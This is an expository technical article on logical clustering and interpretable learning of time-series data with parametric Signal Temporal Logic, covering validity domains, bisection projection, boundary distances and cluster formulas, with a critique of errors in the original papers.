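# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues on logical clustering and interpretable learning of time-series data

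## The problem and the logic used to describe signals

Logical clustering sorts recordings of a system's behaviour by the logical formulas they satisfy. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues presented the method in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* at the 29th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (2017). The user supplies a formula with some of its numbers left blank. For each recording, the method finds numbers at which the recording only just satisfies the formula. It then groups the recordings whose numbers are close together and writes a short formula for each group.

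Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, the first author, and Sanjit Seshia worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Xiaoqing Jin worked at Toyota Motors North America R&D. Deshmukh joined the University of Southern California in August 2017, after five years at Toyota, according to ScholarLink's biography *Dr. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh*.

### Too much data and too few requirements

The method addresses a problem in the design of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. To check whether a self-driving car meets its requirements, engineers either drive it for very long distances or simulate it, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that either approach can produce several gigabytes of traces. A trace is a sequence of time-stamped values, such as sensor readings, the driver's inputs or a variable inside the control software. Designers want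 to know something like "this controller overshoots", meaning that it carries the car past its target path, and seldom care about the values themselves.

Grouping similar traces would help, but only with the right notion of similarity. On a poster about the work, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate this with cars that receive a lane-change command at second 10. Some ignore the command, some change lane and overshoot, and some change lane correctly. An engineer judging the lane change wants all the overshooting cars in one group, however differently they drove beforehand. A measure that compares the overall shapes of the traces can easily fail to group them together.

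Deshmukh, Jin and Seshia had already worked on a neighbouring problem. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, started from the observation that industrial requirements are often vague or missing altogether; among the examples they had met were "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". Their answer was to extract precise requirements from a model of the system written in Simulink, a widely used simulation language. The engineer supplies a formula with blanks, and the procedure runs in a loop:

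1. Fit the numbers so that the formula is as demanding as possible while every simulated trace so far still satisfies it.
2. Search the model's possible inputs for a run that violates the fitted formula.
3. If the search finds such a run, add its trace to the collection and return to the first step. Otherwise stop and output the formula.

The first step needs tight numbers because a loose requirement, such as a car never exceeding 500 mph, is true but uninformative. In a model of an automatic transmission, Jin and colleagues first checked whether the vehicle stays within 120 mph and the engine within 4,500 revolutions per minute, and found that the model violated this requirement. The loop then found limits of 155.5 mph and 4,857 revolutions per minute, for which the search found no violations.

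The same loop exposed a fault in a model of an experimental diesel engine controller with more than 4,000 blocks. The authors asked how soon a pressure signal settles near its reference value. The fitted settling time approached the end of the simulation while the error stayed above the tolerance, because the search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, caused by a wrong entry in a lookup table.

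Failing to find a violating run does not prove that a requirement holds, since no algorithm can decide for such systems in general whether a violating run exists. Still, the search gives some reason to think a mined requirement holds beyond the traces at hand. The 2017 method does not provide this evidence because it does not search for runs that would break a formula. It needs only traces, so it can be used where no model exists or where nobody trusts the model. It also looks for several kinds of behaviour within the same collection of traces, whereas requirement mining fits one formula to everything the system does.

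### Signal Temporal Logic

Both methods use formulas in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for describing how real-valued signals behave over time. Temporal logic entered computer science in the late 1970s, when Amir Pnueli used it to reason about programs whose signals are true or false at discrete steps. STL came later, for analog circuits, whose signals take real values in continuous time.

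The simplest STL formulas compare a signal with a number, as in speed > 20. Larger formulas use "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and temporal operators, each of which can carry a time interval:

- **Always**, written G. The formula G[0,10](speed < 120) holds if the speed stays below 120 throughout the next 10 seconds.
- **Eventually**, written F. The formula F[0,5](speed > 20) holds if the speed exceeds 20 at some moment within the next 5 seconds.
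- **Until**, written U. The formula (brake = 1) U[0,4] (speed < 1) holds if the speed falls below 1 at some moment within the next 4 seconds and the brake stays on at every moment before that.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually A" is shorthand for "true until A", and "always A" is shorthand for "not eventually not A". An operator without an interval applies to the rest of the trace.

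Formulas nest, and much of the usefulness of the language comes from this. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues express overshoot after a lane change as

F( lane_change ∧ F(0,τ](x − x_ref > a) ).

Here x is the car's position and x_ref is its desired position. The outer "eventually" requires that a lane change occur at some moment, and the inner one requires that the car deviate from x_ref by more than a within τ seconds of that moment. STL cannot express control theory's definition of stability, which has the form "for every tolerance there is a starting range such that...", because the language cannot quantify over numbers.

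### Templates and monotonicity

The overshoot formula has parameters, a and τ, where an STL formula needs numbers. Such a formula is a template, written in parametric STL (PSTL), which Asarin, Donzé and colleagues introduced in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (2012). A parameter can stand for a threshold on a signal's value or for an endpoint of a time interval. A valuation assigns a number to every parameter. For example, the valuation τ = 10, c = 1.2 turns the template G[0,τ](x > c) into the STL formula G[0,10](x > 1.2). Each valuation is a point in the parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter.

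Logical clustering uses monotonic templates. A template is monotonically increasing in a parameter p if, with the other parameters fixed, every trace that satisfies it at one value of p also satisfies it at every larger value. It is monotonically decreasing if the same holds for every smaller value. A monotonic template is either increasing or decreasing in each of its parameters, and the direction may differ between parameters.

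In the overshoot template, decreasing a or increasing τ makes the formula easier to satisfy. A car that strays by more than 2 units within 3 seconds has also strayed by more than 1 unit within 5 seconds. The direction of this effect depends on the operator as well as the parameter. In G[0,τ](x > c), a larger τ makes the formula harder to satisfy, because the signal has to stay above c for longer.

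A parameter that occurs twice can break this property. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the template

F( (x ≤ h) ∧ F[0,w](x ≥ h) ),

which holds if the signal is at or below some level h and, within w seconds, at or above it. Take a signal that is always 0, and let w be 1. At h = −1 the formula fails, because the signal never goes as low as −1. At h = 0 it holds. At h = 1 it fails again, because the signal never climbs to 1. As h rises, the answer goes from no to yes and back to no. One occurrence of h becomes easier to satisfy as h grows and the other becomes harder, so the two pull against each other.

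The authors' repair is to give each occurrence its own parameter:

F( (x ≤ h₁) ∧ F[0,w](x ≥ h₂) ).

Raising h₁, lowering h₂ or lengthening w can now only make the template easier to satisfy. But the repair also changes the question, because the new template has three parameters instead of two and admits valuations that no longer describe a signal meeting a single level. With h₁ = 5 and h₂ = −5, for example, the constant signal satisfies it trivially. The new template is equivalent to the old one only when h₁ equals h₂. Another repair the authors mention is to fix one of the troublesome parameters at a constant.

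A template can be monotonic in a parameter that appears more than once. The template G[τ,τ+1]( (x ≥ 3) ⇒ F(x < 3) ) contains τ at both ends of an interval, where ⇒ means "implies" and F, "eventually", refers only to strictly later times. It requires that whenever x is at least 3 during the one-second window starting at τ, x later drops below 3. Simple rules that infer monotonicity from a formula's form do not cover this case, but Jin and colleagues used a program that decides logical constraints to show, in about a tenth of a second, that the template is monotonically decreasing in τ. They also proved that no algorithm can determine for every template whether it is monotonic.

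### Two traces and their validity domains

A simplified version of the overshoot template makes these ideas concrete. Let d be the car's deviation from its desired path, and count time in seconds from the lane change. The template is

φ(a, τ) = F[0,τ](d > a),

or in words, "within τ seconds d exceeds a". Let a range from 0 to 4 and τ from 0 to 10. Two traces will serve as test cases:

- **Trace P** rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 2 seconds and stays at 1.
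- **Trace Q** is 0 until second 2, jumps to 0.85 and stays there, then jumps to 3 at second 9 and stays there.

The validity domain of a trace is the set of valuations for which the trace satisfies the template. It is easy to work out for φ, because only the largest deviation up to time τ matters. If that deviation exceeds a, the formula holds.

For P the maximum is τ/2 during the first 2 seconds and 1 afterwards. Its validity domain therefore consists of all valuations with a ≤ τ/2 and a ≤ 1. For Q the maximum is 0 before second 2, then 0.85 until second 9, then 3. Its validity domain is the union of two rectangles, one with a ≤ 0.85 and τ ≥ 2, the other with a ≤ 3 and τ ≥ 9. (Strictly, P fails at a = 1, since it never exceeds 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the validity domain as a closed set, so the figures here count the edge as part of it.)

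| Time allowed (τ) | Largest a for P | Largest a for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |

The boundary separates the validity domain from the rest of the parameter space. With τ on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical, P's boundary is a ramp followed by a level stretch, and Q's is a staircase with two steps. The formula becomes more demanding as a increases or τ decreases, and the boundary shows the trade-off between them. Beyond a certain point, a trace can satisfy a stricter value of one parameter only if the other is relaxed. On P's ramp, each extra second allows the threshold to rise by 0.5. For Q, increasing τ from 2 seconds to 8 does not allow a higher threshold, but at 9 seconds the threshold can jump from 0.85 to 3.

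Asarin and colleagues compare the boundary to a Pareto front, the set of best available compromises in a problem with several objectives. But where the boundary is level, not every point on it is a best compromise. The valuations a = 1, τ = 8 and a = 1, τ = 2 both lie on P's boundary, but the second is more demanding because it has the same threshold with less time. P's best compromises are therefore only the points on the ramp. Q has two, at a = 0.85, τ = 2 and at a = 3, τ = 9.

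Of the formulas φ(0.5, 1.5) and φ(2, 9.5), P satisfies only the first and Q only the second, so neither trace dominates the other and neither formula implies the other. Monotonicity alone cannot rank these formulas, because it ranks two valuations only when one is at least as demanding as the other in both parameters.

The validity domain of a collection of traces is the overlap of their individual domains, since it contains only the valuations that work for every trace. For P and Q together, a can go up to 0.85 from second 2 and up to 1 from second 9. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues draw a joint domain for three well-behaved lane changes. Its boundary follows the slowest-rising trace up to the lowest of the three peaks. They add that all the traces trivially satisfy the formula for thresholds above this peak, but this must be a mistake, because a trace that peaks at 1 cannot exceed 1.5.

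Validity domains for real traces and richer templates cannot be worked out by hand. Asarin and colleagues tried to compute them exactly for a template with three parameters, about a signal that must return below a threshold after a disturbance. With 16 samples of the signal, the computation took 84 seconds and produced a description with 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, it had not finished after 10 minutes. Their alternative was to test single valuations and use monotonicity to extend each result to other valuations. If P satisfies φ(0.5, 3), every valuation with a smaller a and a larger τ also belongs to P's domain, while a failed test rules out every more demanding valuation. A modest number of tests can then approximate the boundary from both sides, although the number needed for a given precision still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

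The template determines what information about a trace the boundary keeps. Under φ, the boundary records only the largest deviation reached so far. A car that drifts 1 unit off its path by second 2 and then returns has the same boundary as P, which never returns.

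## Turning each signal into a point and grouping the points

Standard clustering tools work on points, but a boundary is a curve or a surface. Logical clustering therefore replaces each trace's boundary with a single point on it. The rule that picks this point is called the projection. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a lexicographic order. The user ranks the parameters, and the projection makes the first as demanding as the trace allows, then the second as demanding as possible given the first, and so on.

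### Finding the point by bisection

The procedure needs only a program that can check whether a trace satisfies a given formula:

1. Set every parameter to the weakest value in its range. If the trace fails even this formula, no valuation works and the search stops. It also stops if the trace satisfies the formula with every parameter at its strongest value.
2. Try the middle of the first parameter's range. If the formula holds there, discard the weaker half of the range. If it fails, discard the stronger half.
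3. Repeat until the remaining interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance, and fix the parameter at the end where the formula holds.
4. Do the same for the next parameter, leaving those further down the ranking at their weakest values.

Trace P, for example, has a deviation d that rises to 1 over two seconds and stays there. The template is F[0,τ](d > a), with a ranked first and a tolerance of 0.01. The search keeps τ at 10 while it looks for a. The formula fails at a = 2 and at a = 1, because P never exceeds 1, but holds at a = 0.5. After nine checks, a lies between 0.992 and 1, and the search fixes it at 0.992. The search then varies τ. The formula holds at 5 and 2.5 but fails at 1.25, and after ten checks the search settles on τ = 1.992. The resulting point is within the tolerance of a = 1, τ = 2, the corner where the sloping part of P's boundary meets the level part.

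It matters which end of the interval the search keeps, because if it had fixed a at 1, no value of τ would have worked. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that the search returns the lower bound, but in their pseudocode the formula holds at the upper bound. *Mining Interpretable Spatio-temporal Logic Properties for Spatially Distributed Systems* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Nenzi, 2021) restates the algorithm for data recorded at many locations, and its version returns the end where the formula holds.

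Bisection relies on monotonicity in two ways. First, along any one parameter the answer can switch between "fails" and "holds" only once, so a single check rules out half the range. Without monotonicity, a search that began by testing the ends of the range could miss a level that works, as it would for the constant signal from the earlier example, which satisfies its non-monotonic template only at h = 0. Second, monotonicity is why the search keeps the other parameters at their weakest values until it reaches them. If P fails at a = 2 with 10 seconds allowed, it also fails at a = 2 with any shorter time, so one check covers every τ. A search that held τ at 1 would have stopped at a = 0.5.

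Bisection needs about log₂(r/ε) checks for a parameter with range r and tolerance ε. That is 9 for a and 10 for τ, or 19 in all, plus the two opening checks. A full grid with the same spacing has 400 × 1,000 = 400,000 valuations. The grid would map the whole validity domain, while bisection finds one point of it. Bisection's advantage grows quickly with the number of parameters, because each new parameter adds to the number of bisection checks but multiplies the number of grid valuations. Five parameters with 1,000 steps each take 50 checks by bisection and 10¹⁵ on a grid. The search also treats each trace separately, so many machines can share the work.

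### Grouping the points

Once every trace is a point, the user can apply ordinary clustering software. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues mostly use Gaussian mixture models, which fit the centre and spread of several bell-shaped distributions to the points and assign each point to the distribution most likely to have produced it. For the lane-change traces, they restricted the distributions to ellipses aligned with the parameter axes.

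They also use spectral clustering, which represents each trace as a node in a graph and weights each edge by the similarity of the two traces it connects. The algorithm uses eigenvectors of the similarity matrix to split the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. It can find irregularly shaped groups, but it does not give a simple description of the region each group occupies.

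The user sets the number of groups. Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall (2022) note in *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* that this is the usual practice in the field. Mohammadinejad and colleagues rely on domain knowledge in some of their case studies. In others they choose the number with the highest silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well each point matches its own group compared with neighbouring ones. The score is higher when groups lie far apart in the parameter space, but two well-separated groups may not differ in any way that matters to an engineer.

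### The comparison with dynamic time warping

To show what a template adds, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran spectral clustering twice on seven lane-change traces. One run used the ordinary distance between the traces' points under the overshoot template, and the other used the dynamic time warping distance, one of the most popular ways to compare time series.

Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axes of two series so that they match as well as possible. Take series x₁, ..., xₘ and y₁, ..., yₘ. A warping path is a list of index pairs (i, j) that starts at (1, 1), ends at (m, m) and at each step moves forward by one place in the first series, the second or both. The distance is the smallest total that any such path can achieve:

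DTW(x, y) = min over paths of Σ (xᵢ − yⱼ)².

Euclidean distance, by contrast, always compares values with the same index. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 differ at two indices, so their Euclidean distance is positive, but their warping distance is zero because a path can match the two peaks.

The overshoot template split the seven traces into three groups. Three followed the desired path with a small overshoot, two overshot by a lot, and two failed to follow it at all. The template can identify the failures because its threshold may be negative. A car that doesn't respond to the command never reaches the new lane, so its position stays below the desired one throughout. The two failed traces had thresholds between −1.3 and −1.1.

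Warping grouped a trace with a small overshoot and one with a much larger overshoot, because the two cars had driven alike before the lane change. The formula sums over the whole recording, so a long stretch of similar driving can outweigh the few terms that a brief overshoot contributes.

The comparison illustrates the idea but is too small to serve as a benchmark. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose the template to answer a question about overshoot, whereas the warping distance, which they describe on their poster as "feature agnostic", used no information about that question. An engineer could have supplied some by removing the part of each signal before the lane change. The authors acknowledge that grouping by shape can be valuable in other settings.

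Warping is also a weaker alternative to logical clustering than its popularity suggests. Holder and colleagues tested it with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each series to the nearest of k averages, and it did worse than Euclidean distance. A larger study, *Time-Series Clustering* (Paparrizos and Bogireddy, 2025), compared 84 methods on 128 datasets. A version of k-means adapted to warping beat the plain version on only 47 of them, and no method significantly outperformed k-Shape, a shape-based algorithm about ten years old. These benchmarks score a method by how well its groups match the class labels that come with each dataset. To be tested on these benchmarks, logical clustering would also need a template for each dataset, and its results would depend heavily on who wrote the templates.

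### How the ranking changes the groups

The user's ranking of the parameters can decide which traces are grouped together. Trace Q deviates by 0.85 starting at second 2 and by 3 starting at second 9. If a is ranked first, the search finds the largest deviation and then when it occurs, which puts P at (1, 2) and Q at (3, 9). If τ is ranked first, the search holds a at 0 and finds the earliest deviation of any size. P leaves its path at once but has hardly strayed by then, so both τ and a end up near zero. Q first leaves its path at second 2, by 0.85, which puts it at (0.85, 2).

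A third trace shows what this does to the groups. Let R jump to 0.85 at second 2 and stay there.

| Trace | Point (a, τ) with a ranked first | Point (a, τ) with τ ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | about (0, 0) |
| Q | (3, 9) | (0.85, 2) |
| R | (0.85, 2) | (0.85, 2) |

If a is ranked first, R lies next to P, and Q is far from both. If τ is ranked first, R coincides with Q, and P is apart from them. R's point is the same under every ranking because R has only one best compromise.

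Both groupings are valid. An engineer who worries about the worst deviation should rank a first, and one who wants to know how soon a car starts to stray should rank τ first. Mohammadinejad and colleagues defend the ranking on these grounds and report that the priorities were clear in all their case studies. One of their templates, for a bike-sharing scheme in Edinburgh, requires that for the next three hours some station within distance d has more than c bikes. A user who cares more about walking distance ranks d first, and one who cares more about the number of bikes ranks c first.

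But with two parameters, a ranking always picks one end of the range of best compromises and never a point in between, so it doesn't suit someone interested in the trade-off itself. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues called a principled way to select the projection a "key missing component" of their work. They offered one alternative, which gives each parameter a weight and picks the boundary point with the smallest weighted sum, but they left the choice of weights to future work. That choice affects which traces look similar. Minimising τ − 3a, for instance, sends P to (1, 2) and Q to (0.85, 2), so the two traces now look alike.

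### Comparing whole boundaries

A year later, three of the four authors and two new colleagues published *Time-Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which dropped the ranking and compared entire boundaries.

Their motivating example has six short recordings of car speeds on a freeway. Two cars slow from free-flowing traffic into stop-and-go traffic, and a user would want these two very close together. Three others end up driving freely and should form a second group. The last is stuck throughout and should stand apart. The template is "after time τ, the speed is always below h". Most of the six boundaries start and end at nearly the same points and differ only in the middle, so any lexicographic order would map almost all of the cars to the same place. The distance between boundaries produced the desired groups, but averages and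 standard deviations of speed and acceleration did not.

This distance is the Hausdorff distance. For two boundaries A and B, it is

d_H(A, B) = max( sup_{x∈A} inf_{y∈B} d(x, y), sup_{y∈B} inf_{x∈A} d(x, y) ).

Here d is a distance between valuations, inf is the smallest value and sup the largest. The formula takes the distance from each point on A to the nearest point on B and keeps the largest of these distances. It then does the same with A and B exchanged, and uses the larger of the two results. Two boundaries are therefore close only if every point on each is near some point on the other. The authors wanted a measure that reacts strongly to outliers because they considered an outlying stretch of boundary a large departure from the specification.

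For P, Q and R, we divide a by 4 and τ by 10 so that both run from 0 to 1, and take d to be the larger of the two coordinate differences. The widest gap between the boundaries of P and Q is at Q's top step, which lies at a = 3, 2 units above P's boundary, so their distance is 2/4 = 0.5. The distance between P and R is 0.2, because P's boundary begins at second 0 and R's at second 2. The distance between Q and R is about 0.54. P and R are the closest pair, and finding this required no ranking. Traces with the same boundary still have distance zero, even if the cars drove very differently.

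A computer cannot compare infinitely many points, so the authors enclose each boundary in rectangles, using an algorithm by Oded Maler:

1. Start with the whole parameter space as one rectangle. Its diagonal runs from the most demanding corner to the least demanding one.
2. Bisect along the diagonal to find where it crosses the boundary.
3. Discard the valuations that are more demanding than the crossing point in every parameter and those that are less demanding in every parameter, since monotonicity already settles them. With two parameters, two smaller rectangles remain.
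4. Repeat inside each remaining rectangle.

The Hausdorff distance between the corners of the two sets of rectangles then approximates the distance between the boundaries, with an error of at most twice the longest edge of any rectangle. The paper's proof that the error shrinks to zero assumes that this longest edge at least halves in every round, which is not always true. For example, if the boundary crosses the diagonal of a unit square a tenth of the way along, the remaining rectangles measure 0.1 by 0.9. The error bound still holds, but reaching a given precision may take more rounds than the proof implies.

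Software for this step is freely available. The Python library *Monotone Bipartitions* returns the distance between two boundaries as an interval that contains the true value, and offers projections by lexicographic order or along a line. Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, has a library based on the same algorithm by Maler.

The comparison takes much more computation than finding a single point. With two parameters, five rounds of subdivision take 31 searches per trace, compared with two for the lexicographic projection. With n parameters, there can be up to (2ⁿ − 2)ⁱ rectangles after i rounds. Five rounds give at most 32 rectangles for two parameters, 7,776 for three and 24.3 million for five. An efficient program can skip rectangles that cannot affect the distance, but the growth still limits the method to templates with few parameters. A clustering algorithm that needs the distance between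 every pair of traces must also compute almost 18 million distances for 6,000 traces.

### Finding slow-downs on a freeway

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried the new distance on 5,979 speed recordings from the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles, the source of the lane-changing data in their 2017 paper. They used the template from the six-car example to look for cars that run into a traffic slow-down. They rescaled both time and speed, setting 70 mph to 1 because 80% of the vehicles stayed below that speed.

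The Hausdorff distance takes a fair amount of computation, so they first used a filter that takes less. They drew two lines through the most demanding corner of the parameter space and recorded where each boundary crossed them. Boundaries that are close in Hausdorff distance must cross a line at nearby points, so the crossings can rule out traces that are far apart. But boundaries can also cross a line at nearby points without being close. For example, the diagonal crosses the boundaries of P and Q at almost the same point, (1, 7.5) and (0.85, 7.9), although the boundaries are 0.5 apart.

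The authors discarded recordings whose boundaries did not cross the lines within the parameter space and fitted a Gaussian mixture with five groups to the rest. An idealised slow-down, taken from the six-car example, fell into a group of 765 recordings. They used the boundary distance only within this group, to measure how far each recording lay from the ideal one. They identified 390 slow-downs, all at a distance below 0.3.

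The filter reduced the number of Hausdorff distances from millions to 765, which makes the procedure practical. Its accuracy is uncertain because the authors judged the result by looking at a plot of the recordings and had no independent labels. A distance of 0.3 is fairly generous, as it allows speed thresholds to differ by up to 21 mph. Any slow-down that the filter placed outside the group of 765 never reached the second stage.

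The user no longer ranks the parameters but still has to make several choices. The freeway study required a template, a scale for speed and time, two lines (which the researchers say they picked arbitrarily), a number of groups, an ideal trace and a cut-off distance. Changing the scale alone can reverse a result. If a ranged from 0 to 40 in the example with P, Q and R, differences in deviation would shrink to a tenth of their size. Q and R would then be the closest pair, about 0.05 apart, while P would be 0.2 from both. Mohammadinejad and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the boundary method, kept the lexicographic projection in 2021 and left the comparison of boundaries for later work.

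The method still has to reduce each boundary to a point before it can describe a group by a formula, but with the new distance it does this after the grouping. The authors try lines at a range of angles through the most demanding corner and look for the one on which the crossing points of different groups lie farthest apart. On the freeway data, no single line separated the groups well enough, so they used two.

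## Turning a group into a formula that people can read

Clustering shows an engineer which traces belong together but not what they have in common. Logical clustering therefore ends by writing a formula that describes each cluster. The shape used to enclose the cluster's points determines whether the formula is readable.

### From an ellipse to a box

A Gaussian mixture model encloses each cluster in an ellipse. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write out the description this gives for one of the lane-change clusters:

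F( lane_change ∧ F[0,τ](x − x_ref > a) ) ∧ ( (c₁τ − c₂)² + (c₃a − c₄)² < c₅² ),

where c₁ to c₅ are constants. They call the result inscrutable. It isn't an STL formula either, because a and τ still have no values. It stands for infinitely many STL formulas, one for each point inside the ellipse. The condition also ties the two parameters together, so the permitted range of a depends on τ.

A box gives each parameter its own range, such as "a between −1.3 and −1.1, τ between 0.1 and 3.3". The template is easiest to satisfy at one corner of the box, called the weakest corner, and hardest at the opposite one, called the strongest corner. The authors make the box slightly larger than the cluster so that no point lies on its edge.

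A box is a cruder shape than an ellipse. The smallest box around one cluster may contain points from another, and two boxes may overlap, which gives some traces two labels. The authors suggest either making the overlap a separate cluster or asking the designer to decide.

### The formula for a box

The formula for a box uses the template several times with different parameter values. It requires the template to hold at the weakest corner and fail at each corner where exactly one parameter takes its strongest value and the others take their weakest. With n parameters, the template must fail at n corners.

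The authors' example is the cluster of two cars that failed to change lane. Its box has the ranges given above. The weakest corner combines the lowest threshold with the longest time, a = −1.3 and τ = 3.3. The formula is

φ(−1.3, 3.3) ∧ ¬φ(−1.3, 0.1) ∧ ¬φ(−1.1, 3.3).

For a recording with one lane change, the three parts mean:

- At some moment within 3.3 seconds of the lane change, the car is less than 1.3 units short of its desired position.
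- It is not that close within the first 0.1 seconds.
- It is never less than 1.1 units short during the 3.3 seconds.

So the car gets within 1.3 units of where it should be, but never within 1.1. An engineer still has to work out that this means the car failed to change lanes.

The formula's length has a simple bound. If |P| is the number of parameters and |φ| the length of the template, the formula has at most

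(|P| + 1)(|φ| + 2)

symbols. It contains |P| + 1 copies of the template, and each copy adds at most one "not" and one "and". If every name, number and operator counts as one symbol, with an operator's interval counted as part of it, the overshoot template has 9 symbols. The cluster formula then has 31, and the bound is 33.

The bound does not depend on the number of traces or on how they are scattered inside the box. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with methods that can learn arbitrarily long formulas, which designers often find impossible to read. They describe the formula's length as linear in the number of parameters. This is true for a template of fixed length, but templates with more parameters are usually longer, so in practice the formula grows faster than linearly.

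### Simpler regions and representative traces

Some parts of the formula may be unnecessary. If no other cluster lies on one side of a box, the box does not need an edge there. The authors therefore let the formula omit any corners except the weakest. For example, removing the middle part of the lane-change formula drops the requirement that the car take more than 0.1 seconds.

The simplest useful choice excludes only the strongest corner:

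φ(weakest corner) ∧ ¬φ(strongest corner).

With two parameters, this formula describes an L-shaped region. The region contains every valuation at least as demanding as the weakest corner, except those at least as demanding as the strongest corner. The formula has two copies of the template for any number of parameters, whereas the box formula for five parameters has six.

The authors also suggest looking at a cluster's most extreme traces, which they call its representatives. They justify this with a property of boxes and L-shaped regions. If two valuations lie in the region and one is at least as demanding as the other in every parameter, the straight line between them lies in it too. An engineer can then look at the extremes and interpolate between them.

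But the property concerns valuations, not signals, so a trace whose point lies between two others may not look like a mixture of them. The property also does not apply to pairs such as a = 2, τ = 1 and a = 1, τ = 0.5, where each valuation is more demanding in one parameter.

### Which traces satisfy the formula

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, which is worded the same in the preprint and the published text, is meant to connect the box to its formula. It states that there is an STL formula satisfied by exactly those traces that satisfy the template at some valuation in the box. The proof uses the box formula as that formula, but the paper's own definitions show that this is wrong.

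By monotonicity, a trace that satisfies the template anywhere in the box also satisfies it at the weakest corner. The set in the theorem is therefore the set of traces that satisfy φ at the weakest corner, so φ(weakest corner) alone is a suitable formula. The box formula adds conditions, so fewer traces satisfy it.

The proof has an error in the step from sets of valuations to sets of traces. It describes the box as the valuations at least as demanding as the weakest corner, minus those at least as demanding as each excluded corner. It then replaces "minus" with "not". But a trace satisfies the template at many valuations, some inside the box and some outside. The trace can therefore satisfy the template both at a valuation that remains after the subtraction and at an excluded corner.

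An engineer might care less about the theorem than about a more practical property, namely that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when its point lies in the box. This does not hold in general either. Take the simplified template F[0,τ](d > a), with a ranked first, and a box with a from 0.8 to 1.1 and τ from 1.9 to 2.1. The box formula is

φ(0.8, 2.1) ∧ ¬φ(0.8, 1.9) ∧ ¬φ(1.1, 2.1).

Trace P rises steadily to 1 over two seconds. Its point, (1, 2), is inside the box, but its deviation is 0.95 at 1.9 seconds, so φ(0.8, 1.9) holds and P fails the formula. Trace Q jumps to 0.85 at second 2 and to 3 at second 9. Its point, (3, 9), is far outside the box, yet Q satisfies all three parts of the formula.

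The table adds trace R and two new traces, S and T. R jumps to 0.85 at second 2 and stays there, S jumps to 3 at second 2, and T is at 3 from the start.

| Trace | Point (a, τ) | Point in the box? | Holds at the weakest corner? | Satisfies the box formula? | Satisfies the L-shaped formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Q | (3, 9) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| R | (0.85, 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
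| S | (3, 2) | no | yes | no | yes |
| T | (3, 0) | no | yes | no | no |

All five traces belong to the set in Theorem 1, but only Q and R satisfy the box formula.

The box formula is correct for R, S and T because each of these traces has a single strongest valuation, m. The trace satisfies the template at exactly those valuations that are no more demanding than m in any parameter. So if the template holds at the box's weakest corner, m is at least as demanding as that corner in every parameter. If the template also fails at the corner where parameter i is strongest, m is less demanding than the box's strongest value of i. Together, these conditions place m inside the box. Every ranking of the parameters projects the trace to m, so the match is exact, except for traces on the box's edge.

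P and Q each have several best compromises, and the projection keeps only one for each trace. P's point is (1, 2), but P also satisfies φ(0.8, 1.6), which is too fast for the box. Q's point depends on what happens at second 9, but the formula tests only the first 2.1 seconds. The user's ranking determines each trace's point but does not appear in the formula.

Every trace in the cluster satisfies the L-shaped formula. A trace whose point lies inside the box satisfies the template at the weakest corner but cannot satisfy it at the strongest corner, because the projection would then have produced a more demanding point. The formula also admits Q and S, whose points are outside the box, because it tests whether a trace's boundary passes through the box. *Time-Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* describes its own cluster formulas the same way, although those exclude two corners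 and so can reject a trace like P.

To separate the cluster from traces like Q and S, an engineer can test the first-ranked parameter as the projection does, with τ at its maximum of 10. The formula φ(0.8, 10) ∧ ¬φ(1.1, 10) accepts P and R and rejects the other three. It would also accept a car that first strays by 1 unit at second 7, because it doesn't limit when the car strays. Adding that limit is harder, because the projection finds τ at each trace's own largest deviation and an STL formula can contain only fixed numbers.

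These errors matter most when someone uses the formula to label new recordings. Anyone with the original traces can easily detect them by checking how many members of each cluster satisfy that cluster's formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do not report such a check.

### The contradictory formulas of 2018

The 2018 paper contains a simpler error. Its template φ(τ, h) requires that the speed always be below h after time τ, so larger values of both parameters make it easier to satisfy. For the first of the two boxes that describe freeway slow-downs, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues print

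φ(0.27, 0.55) ∧ ¬φ(0.38, 0.55) ∧ ¬φ(0.27, 0.76).

No trace can satisfy this. If a car stays below 0.55 from time 0.27 onwards, it also stays below 0.55 from time 0.38 onwards, which the second part forbids. The first part uses the strongest corner where it should use the weakest. The other two are correct, so the repaired formula is

φ(0.38, 0.76) ∧ ¬φ(0.38, 0.55) ∧ ¬φ(0.27, 0.76).

With one unit of speed equal to 70 mph, the car reaches about 53 mph at some moment between times 0.27 and 0.38. It stays below that speed afterwards but reaches 38.5 mph at least once after time 0.38.

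The second box has the same error, and its repaired formula is

φ(0.62, 0.31) ∧ ¬φ(0.62, 0.17) ∧ ¬φ(0.35, 0.31).

Together, the repaired formulas describe a car that slows from at least 53 mph to less than 22 mph, which is plausible. The preprint and the published version both contain the contradictory formulas, and a smaller worked example in the paper has the same mistake. The error does not affect the 390 slow-downs the authors found, because they identified those by the distance between boundaries. But a monitoring program that used the printed formulas would never report a slow-down.

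### Can people read temporal logic?

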